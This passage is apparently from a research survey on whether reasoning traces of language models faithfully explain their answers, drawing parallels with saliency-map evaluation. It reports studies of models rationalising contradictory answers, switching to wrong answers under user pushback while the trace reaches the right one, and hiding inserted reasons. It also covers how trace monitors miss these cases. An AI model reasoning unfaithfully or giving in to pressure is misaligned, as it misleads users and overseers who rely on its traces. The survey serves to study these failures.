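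Jacovi and Goldberg noted that fragility counts against a saliency map only if similar decisions come from similar reasoning. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers too easily assume they do. Attacks on predictions show that a network can process two images very differently even when they look identical to people. Requiring the same label for both images doesn't rule this out, because we can infer little from a label about how the network reached it. In a two-label task, a network that reasoned at random would still repeat its answer half the time.

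This objection has more force for two-way text classifiers than for the image experiments. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the probabilities of all the labels almost constant, and random reasoning would be very unlikely to produce such a close match. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiment, altering a photograph of a bull mastiff greatly changed the gradient map but only moved the network's confidence from 0.7308 to 0.7307. But an identical output doesn't guarantee an identical computation, since max(x₁, x₂) can return the same value whichever input is larger.

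In some models, a small change to the input has to change the explanation. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first checks one feature. If the threshold is 3, inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, which may use entirely different features from then on. Correct explanations for the two inputs would then differ sharply, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of them. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes the same trade-off between stability and faithfulness, and cites a proof by Tan and Tian that robust models have more robust explanations than non-robust ones. That suggests making the network itself more robust, so that its explanations become more stable without becoming less accurate.

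Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who argue for stable explanations, accept that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. They imagine a classifier that relies partly on the object in a photograph and partly on background noise, whose effect varies from image to image. Someone debugging the classifier needs a saliency map that includes the noise, but someone using the classifier to learn about the object should want a map that leaves the noise out and is more stable than the classifier itself.

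Safety work is closer to debugging, so an accurate map that changes sharply between similar inputs seems better for it than a smooth map that hides what the network is doing. But fragility does mean that we can't assume the map for one input also describes similar inputs.

### Separating the effect of an edit from chance

A gradient map depends only on the network and the image, so if the map changes after the image is edited, the edit caused the change. LIME's maps can vary between runs on the same image because LIME removes random parts of the input. Reasoning traces vary much more, and two traces from the same prompt can differ as much as two traces from different prompts.

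Experiments on traces therefore need a baseline. If d measures the difference between two traces, the effect of an edit is roughly

(average d between a trace from the original prompt and one from the edited prompt) − (average d between two traces from the original prompt)

Suppose the first average is 0.24 and the second is 0.20. The edit adds only 0.04, so a researcher who took one trace from each prompt would overstate its effect sixfold. Turning off the randomness doesn't fully solve this. The model then always picks the most likely token, and if two tokens are nearly tied early in the trace, a trivial edit can change which one it picks and, with it, the rest of the trace.

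*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) shows why the baseline matters. Ismailov and Asanova edited 50 programming problems, asked six models to solve each version, and ran the code on the original problem's tests. For three reasoning models, they also measured how the written rationale changed when they replaced the function's name with a neutral placeholder and then replaced ordinary words with obscure ones, such as "characters" with "phonemes". They converted each rationale into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed the cosine distance between the lists. A distance of zero means the text is the same, and they judged that rationales 0.30 or more apart sound noticeably different to a reader.

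More than half of the rationales that drifted by at least 0.30 still came with code that passed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova conclude that large drift is narrative noise, not evidence that the model has adapted to the new task. The pass rates partly support this conclusion. Only about half of all the code for this set of prompts passed, so drift was of little use in predicting whether the code would pass.

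It is unclear how much of the drift came from the edits, because the study took one random sample per prompt and reports no comparison of repeated samples from the same prompt. Masking the function's name appeared to raise the median distance from 0 to about 0.24, and the paper calls this the biggest trigger of drift. But the 0 is the distance between the first rationale and itself, while the 0.24 compares two separate samples and so includes all the variation from sampling. The further rise with added jargon is better evidence of an effect, although some of it may come from models repeating the new words.

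Code that passes the original tests may also be wrong for the new problem. When a problem asked for sequences of "morphemes" instead of "characters", the models kept splitting the text at spaces. Although the wording of one rationale had changed, its reference to "non-space characters (morphemes)" showed that the model was treating the new term as the old one.

### Wording and reasons

340 + 68 and 240 + 168 are different ways to compute 17 × 24. A trace that says twenty 17s are 340 and four 17s are 68 differs only in wording from one that writes 340 + 68. The random noise in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment was more like rewording, since it changed which pixels ranked highest but largely kept the map's shape. Shifting the map's highlighted area from a truck to a cloud is more like giving a different reason.

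Cosine distance is a poor measure of how much an edit interferes with a trace's reasoning. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026), a person rated 96 edited traces from 0 to 3 by how much each edit interfered with the reasoning and shifted support to another answer. These ratings had a correlation of −0.06 with cosine distance and 0.89 with the ratings of a language model that saw the question and the rating criteria. An edit that calls bacon a vegetable instead of a meat changes the meaning of a sentence a lot, but whether it affects the argument depends on the question.

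Those traces contained planted mistakes and paraphrases, so the result may not apply exactly to the drift in the code study. It still gives good grounds to doubt that a distance of 0.30 means a model has given different reasons. A better comparison would have a judge list the facts and steps in each trace, and check whether those differ more between prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt.

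Le and colleagues also found that trivial edits to a question often changed the answers of four small models, in many cases more than 20% of the time. An experimenter who rewords a question may change the answer along with the trace, and so has less control than an attacker on images, who can search for a change that keeps the label the same.

### Coherent arguments for contradictory answers

Reversing a question avoids some of these difficulties, because the right answer should change. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, has contradicted itself.

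One pair of questions compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense, and again answered no. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing. In 200 runs of each question, the model answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

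The dataset has 4,834 such pairs about dates, lengths, areas and locations. Each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points across similar questions, and it did worse on the question where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

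| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
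| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think before answering cut its rate sharply, though the lowest figure is partly due to the model declining to give clear answers. It did so at least once on 27% of the questions with the smaller thinking budget, compared with 6.5% with the larger one.

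Unlike the code study, this study includes a sampling baseline. The rate for GPT-4o-mini stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at three levels of randomness. For eight models with low rates, the researchers drew 100 responses per question and found that on average 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria. The other 24% appear to have met them by chance the first time, as expected when picking the most lopsided results out of thousands.

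The researchers also resampled answers to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, where models sometimes reach a right answer through a clearly illogical step. In one trace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example, which failed, and then ruled out every remaining case after what it called a "careful examination of the constraints". On problems where the researchers had confirmed such a shortcut, 65% of new attempts contained one, compared with 18.8% overall, so the shortcuts were not just unlucky samples.

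It is less certain that the contradictory pairs show unfaithful reasoning, because the order of the names in a question might affect which facts a model recalls. If it recalls the wrong release date for a film and answers from that date, its trace is mistaken but faithful. In the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs changed the facts but kept the same argument, which could be failures of recall. Recall can't explain another 18%, where the argument changed and the facts stayed the same. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect rationalisation in both groups, partly because they could detect some of the bias towards yes or no inside the models before the reasoning began.

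Ambiguous questions also make the lowest rates less reliable. A manual check found that about 2% of the pairs in the dataset were still ambiguous, which is higher than the rate of unfaithful pairs for half of the models in the table. Not every ambiguous pair will produce a contradiction, but even a few could account for much of a rate like 0.37%. GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49% is too high for ambiguity to explain.

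Asking a model a question and its reverse is a stronger test than changing a saliency map by altering the input. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one of the reasoning traces must support a false conclusion, whereas two different saliency maps can both be correct, as the gradients of max are on either side of a tie. But each trace looks fine by itself, so a monitor that reads only one of them can't detect the contradiction.

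### A right trace with a wrong answer

Attacks on saliency maps change the explanation but not the answer, and the opposite can happen with reasoning traces. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions and then pushed back eight times, with expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of wrong answers, but no new evidence. Qwen3-32B, for example, correctly answered C to a question about where tonsil tissue is found. After the user asked "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again in its trace and concluded that the answer was C, but then told the user it was D.

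Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off. For each question that the model first got right and later got wrong, they checked whether the trace still reached the right answer when the model first switched its answer. A language model read the trace and reported its conclusion, without seeing the question or the correct answer. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

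| Questions | Thinking | First switches to a wrong answer | Trace still right | Trace not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 67 | 34 (51%) | 33 |
| General knowledge | Off | 179 | 23 (13%) | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | On | 40 | 20 (50%) | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | Off | 82 | 12 (15%) | 70 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, but the counts suggest a weaker claim. On the general knowledge questions, thinking reduced the number of switches in which the trace also went wrong from 156 to 33, while switches with a right trace rose only from 23 to 34. Much of the rise in the share of switches with a right trace, from 13% to 51%, therefore comes from the drop in switches with a wrong one. Overall, thinking made the model more resistant to pressure.

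The mismatch between trace and answer seems real. GPT-4o, as a second judge, read 100 traces that the first judge had marked as right even though the final answer was wrong. It agreed with the first judge on 86, found no clear conclusion in 13, and disagreed on one. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes its reasoning in a separate channel, had a similar figure on MMLU-Pro (53%), but from only 17 switches.

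A monitor that read only these traces would predict the wrong output, although comparing the trace with the answer would reveal that something had gone wrong. Using the trace to repair the answer is harder. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match the trace's conclusion, the rewrite harmed 56% of the general knowledge cases where they intervened and corrected 13%. After several rounds of pressure, a trace also contains the user's preferred option, and the rewritten answer often adopted that option instead of the trace's conclusion.

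Chance may account for some of the switches. Just after the trace ended, the model's most likely answer was still the right one in 84% of these cases, but it gave the right letter an average probability of only 0.82. Over eight rounds, a model with those probabilities would sometimes give a wrong letter even without pressure. Repeating the question eight times without pushback would show how often. Pressure probably matters too, since the switches were concentrated in the rounds where the user suggested a specific wrong answer.

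The gap was smaller on grade-school arithmetic, where the trace was still right in 32% of 25 switches. Li and colleagues say this is because the answer to such a problem is the last step of the calculation, which leaves little room for the trace and the answer to differ.

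## Experiments that scramble the model or its training data

The attacks on saliency maps tested whether the map could change while the network's answer stayed fixed. A researcher can instead destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this to several image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some popular maps barely changed.

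### Random weights and random labels

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the saliency maps for the same image before and after. One version randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output layer to the input, until no trained weights remained. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The other version randomised only one layer in each trial and left the others as trained.

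In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Large networks can memorise random labels, so this one matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

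Whether a map has changed depends on how we compare the two versions. Suppose we take f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ again and replace its weights with 1 and −2. The gradient goes from (3, 1) to (1, −2). At the input (1, 10), gradient times input goes from (3, 10) to (1, −20). x₂ still ranks first by absolute value, but its sign has flipped. Adebayo and colleagues therefore computed rank correlations both with and without signs. They also compared the edges in the two maps and used SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look.

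| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to score regions | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | The previous two multiplied together | Failed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Gradients multiplied by the input or its distance from a baseline | Depended on the measure |

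For the last two methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation also stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is, and even a random gradient produces a picture of the digit.

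### The edge detector

An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply in an image, without using a neural network, training or labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs, and it looked strikingly like the maps from guided backpropagation. The comparison is persuasive because readers can see for themselves that an image made without a classifier looks like a good explanation of one. Someone who expects a classifier to recognise a bird by its shape will see the bird's outline and take it as confirmation.

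Adebayo and colleagues also showed how a saliency map can highlight edges even when the network has learned nothing. Suppose a network slides a single 3 by 3 filter over the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a uniform region, such as a clear sky, the units are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge the states differ, so the gradients differ too, even if the filter is random. They only suggest that something similar happens in deep networks.

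### Whether the images made the test unfair

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map might stay the same because of the images. A handwritten digit, for example, is the only thing in its picture, so a random network may respond mostly to the digit, as a trained network should. The correct map could then be nearly the same for both. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, might have the same problem.

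They treat the task as a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests. To remove its influence, they average over tasks:

effect of training on the map of x = Σₜ P(t | x) · [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)]

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random one. The original tests included only ordinary tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which the trained and random networks should have different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. They also paired ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation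 highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one. Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks.

This finding refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of what a network has learned. The researchers judged example maps by eye, but they knew which object mattered in these tasks. The finding doesn't make the method much more useful on ordinary photographs. If a random network and a trained one give the same map of a digit, that map may be correct for both, but no one can use it to determine whether the network has learned to read digits.

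### How much a map should change

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began by asking why guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test, but better when they blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell.

Part of their answer is that SSIM rewards noise. It includes the term

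(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in matching patches of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated maps of random noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may be why they did so well.

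Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising from the top down leaves too much of the network in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the lake a score near zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. By their theorem, when the strong group pushes that unit up, the chance that the weak group pushes it up even more is about 3%.

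Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the scores of its 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The saliency map barely changed, which was appropriate because the network was still doing much the same thing.

This second argument applies to partial randomisation, so it does not explain why guided backpropagation gave nearly the same maps on ImageNet after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation, that even an untrained network can pick out the main object, fits that result better.

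### What a pass or a failure means

The results also vary with the network and the type of data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods on three detectors and concluded that passing the checks depended more on the detector than on the method. Guided backpropagation did badly on Faster R-CNN but well on EfficientDet-D0. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical on that detector.

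Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that after they randomised the network, integrated gradients still reflected the structure of an image but not that of a sentence. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and researchers add up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores partly cancel in the sum, so little of the input's own pattern remains.

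An unchanged map is therefore evidence against a saliency method only if the randomisation changed what the network computes, the old and new networks should have different explanations for that image, and the measure can detect the difference. When these conditions hold, the failure is serious, which none of the critics dispute. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

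Passing these tests shows very little about faithfulness, since pure noise passes. The plain gradient also passes, but its maps can change completely while the label stays the same.

### A version of the test for reasoning traces

Applying the first test directly to a language model would be pointless. With random weights the model would write gibberish, so its trace would always change. This would only confirm that the trace depends on the weights, which is already certain because the model writes it. The test would not settle whether the content of the trace has anything to do with how the model reaches its answer.

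A closer counterpart is to train a model on corrupted traces paired with correct answers and see how well it does. This reverses the roles, since the researcher scrambles the explanation and measures the answer. If the model does just as well after learning to write irrelevant traces, a good answer doesn't show that the trace before it was relevant. But a model trained on correct traces may still use them, because the two models may have learned to solve the problem in different ways.

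### Search logs from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through 30 by 30 mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded each cell the algorithm considered and the estimated length of a path through it. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step of the traces that the models wrote.

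For a second model, they swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze.

| Training traces | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| None | 10.0% | – |

Traces helped even when they came from the wrong maze. On some unfamiliar kinds of maze, the model trained on swapped traces did much better than the one trained on correct traces. For example, when both were trained on one irregular type of maze and tested on another, the model trained on swapped traces scored 95.4% and the other scored 62.1%.

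Training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on only one kind. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than meaning, and *Position* (2025), a paper arguing against calling such text "reasoning", interprets the result similarly. Alternatively, a model trained on mostly correct traces may learn to rely on their content, and so lose accuracy when some are wrong.

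Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct paths, did not reliably make the traces more valid. For the model trained on correct traces of irregular mazes, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### Corrupted traces in grade-school mathematics

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar study on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has. The marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees. All results are remainders after division by 23, so each manatee has 21 + 18 = 16 organs, and the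 answer is 21 × 16 = 14.

Each sentence of the trace defines one quantity, and a program can compare it with the problem. The program counts a trace as valid if the trace has defined every symbol it uses, each step uses the right quantities, the arithmetic is correct, and the last step defines the quantity in the question.

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on problems needing up to 15 operations and tested them on problems needing up to 23. Besides swapping traces, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each training trace, making that part unreadable, and left the later sentences unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

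| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Shuffling the first 10% of sentences barely reduced performance, although none of that model's traces passed the checker. The model's small lead at 23 operations is probably due to chance, since two models trained the same way on correct traces differed by ten points there.

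This result is weaker than it may sound. Because the shuffling always covers whole sentences, it affects 21% of the tokens on average, but the rest of the trace remains readable. The shuffled block still contains the right names and numbers. The first sentence of a correct trace always defines a quantity that depends on no other, which is the easiest kind of step for a model to do without writing it down. The checker rejects the whole trace because of the scrambled opening, even if a person could follow everything after it.

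Swapped traces gave no benefit here, whereas in the mazes these irrelevant traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. The swapped model answered 82% of problems within the training range, but most of those were short, and the model with no trace answered 88%. On longer problems, both did little better than always answering zero, which is right about 15% of the time.

One possible reason is that extra tokens let a model do more computation even when the words mean nothing. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier work in which filler tokens helped on a task whose steps could be done in parallel. The extra computation wouldn't replace writing out the steps in a long chain where each depends on earlier ones, and harder iGSM problems have longer chains.

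### Invalid traces from a model trained on valid ones

The model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones too. On problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, more than in any of its training problems, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376).

Of those 750 traces, 384 (51.2%) would pass every check a reader could make without looking at the problem. In these traces, the model defines its symbols and gets the arithmetic right, but in nearly all of them it uses the wrong quantity somewhere. In one trace on a shorter problem, the model had to add 7 to the number of an owl's organs but added it to the number of the owl's cells instead. Both numbers were zero, so the answer was still right.

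Luck of this kind is common in iGSM, where there are only 23 possible values and many quantities are zero. In 234 of the 384 traces, the wrong step happened to give the right value, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. In ordinary arithmetic, more of these mistakes would probably lead to wrong answers, so the share of correct answers with invalid traces might be lower.

The checker's verdict was still a good guide to whether the answer was right. By the paper's counts, at 23 operations 94% of answers with valid traces were correct, compared with 32% of those with invalid traces. Comparing a trace with the problem therefore gives a monitor good evidence about the answer, but a monitor that only checks whether the argument is tidy will miss many errors.

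Traces can also look more purposeful than they are. Earlier researchers took it as a sign of planning that models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities the question needs, but the training traces contained only those quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems contained no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. The original model also sometimes computed extra quantities when they changed only the question, and about nine in ten of these were needed to answer the old one.

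Puduppully and colleagues conclude only that correct answers, valid traces and signs of planning do not always occur together, and that correct answers become weaker evidence of valid traces as problems get harder than those in training. They did not measure faithfulness, and they do not claim that invalid traces are useless to monitors. An invalid trace may still be faithful if the model really did add 7 to the owl's cells. They also warn against extrapolating directly from such small models to leading ones.

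### Models that can already reason

Studies of larger, pretrained models have used milder corruption. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion weights on 4,618 mathematical traces. Training on correct traces raised its average score on four benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. With 70% of the digits replaced by random ones, the score still rose to 62.0%, but with every digit replaced it fell to 2.7%. Shuffling all the reasoning steps removed the gain, leaving the score at 56.1%. Shuffling the steps therefore did more harm than replacing 70% of the digits, but less than replacing all of them.

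Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained several smaller pretrained models only on traces that ended in wrong answers. On mathematics benchmarks, these models reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct traces. One model's accuracy on the problems for which it had seen only wrong answers rose from about 13% to 35%. Yu and colleagues conclude that such training mainly teaches a way of working through problems.

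That is much weaker evidence against the content of traces than the swapped mazes. One arithmetic error can make a trace's final answer wrong even if every other step is sound, so such traces still contain a lot of relevant reasoning for a model to learn from. A pretrained model also already has mathematical knowledge and may only need to learn to use it step by step.

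## Experiments that edit what the explanation points to

Editing the pixels that a saliency map highlights is a more direct check than a randomisation test, which can't show that those pixels are the right ones. If a dog's face mattered most to the label "dog", covering the face should lower the network's confidence more than covering the same amount of grass. Likewise, if a model reached its answer through a step written in its trace, deleting or changing that step should change the answer, unless the model has another way to get there.

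### Deleting pixels and retraining

In the deletion test, researchers replace pixels with a neutral value, starting with the highest-scored, and plot the network's confidence as they go. The usual summary, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), is the area under this curve, which is small when confidence collapses early. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scored pixels first, so in that test a large area is better. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) that both tests use only the order of the pixels, so two maps that look very different can get the same result.

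The result also depends on which neutral value replaces the input. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), setting only x₁ to zero lowers the output from 13 to 10, and setting only x₂ to zero lowers it to 3. The test therefore favours integrated gradients, which ranks x₂ first, over the plain gradient, which ranks x₁ first. But if x₂ averages 10 and the researcher replaces it with its average, the output doesn't change.

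A bigger problem is that a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the network's training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still there, and the drop came mainly from the unfamiliar holes.

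Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method they are studying, remove the top fraction, and train networks from scratch on what is left. If the method is good, removing its top-ranked pixels should lower accuracy more than removing randomly ranked ones. The table gives the average ImageNet accuracy of five networks with 90% of the pixels removed.

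| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image) | 10.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (average squared gradient over noisy copies) | 11.1% |
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |

The three standard methods at the bottom did worse than random on all three datasets once at least 30% of the pixels were gone.

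This doesn't prove that their maps were worse than random guesses. A missing patch is harder to fill in than a missing pixel surrounded by intact ones, so the test may favour maps that highlight solid regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps. The holes may also carry information, since a network can learn to recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole.

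Retraining also changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the uninformative features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to be removed. But all 16 features share a source of noise, so a model can use the 12 uninformative ones to subtract noise from the other four. The original model apparently did this, and a faithful map of it would assign those 12 features some importance. ROAR identifies information that the remaining features can't replace, which may differ from the information the original network used.

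### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests on traces in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their main model, a chat model with 175 billion weights, wrote about four sentences before answering a multiple-choice question. In one test, they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, or 7.2% of the population. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

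The scores below summarise how often the answer changed across all possible edit positions. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

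The model hardly used its traces on easy science questions. On LogiQA, the traces often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so a trace can influence answers a lot without improving them much. Inserting mistakes scored higher than truncating the trace on every task, though part of the gap may be chance, because the model rewrote the rest of the trace after each mistake.

On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to reason less faithfully, but the result may show only that the larger model needed its traces less. They themselves say that reasoning written after a model has settled on its answer can still be faithful.

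The other two tests checked for useful computation that a reader couldn't see. Replacing the words with a row of dots didn't improve accuracy, though it should have helped as much as the words if the benefit of a trace came only from extra processing time. Paraphrasing the trace should have removed the benefit if it came from a code hidden in the wording, but accuracy stayed about the same.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses filler for a different purpose, replacing the whole trace with a single "..." and counting the trace as faithful if the answer changes. This test has the same weakness as deleting pixels, since the answer might change only because the dots are unusual input. Long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two of the 2023 tasks, and Lanham and colleagues suggested that such text was unlike the model's training data.

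### Inserting thoughts into current models

Newer work edits the traces of models trained to reason. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." They chose questions whose answers almost always included one particular item, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave that item out. Some of these sentences gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans.

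The study collected 45,000 answers, 100 for each combination of question, model and condition. The researchers also asked the models why they hadn't mentioned the item. They counted a reply as an acknowledgement only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Acknowledged, extreme | Acknowledged, plausible |
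|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Text in a trace can clearly control an answer. It is less clear how much these models rely on what they write themselves, because the inserted sentence was a direct command that they would rarely write, and the questions had no correct answer to check it against.

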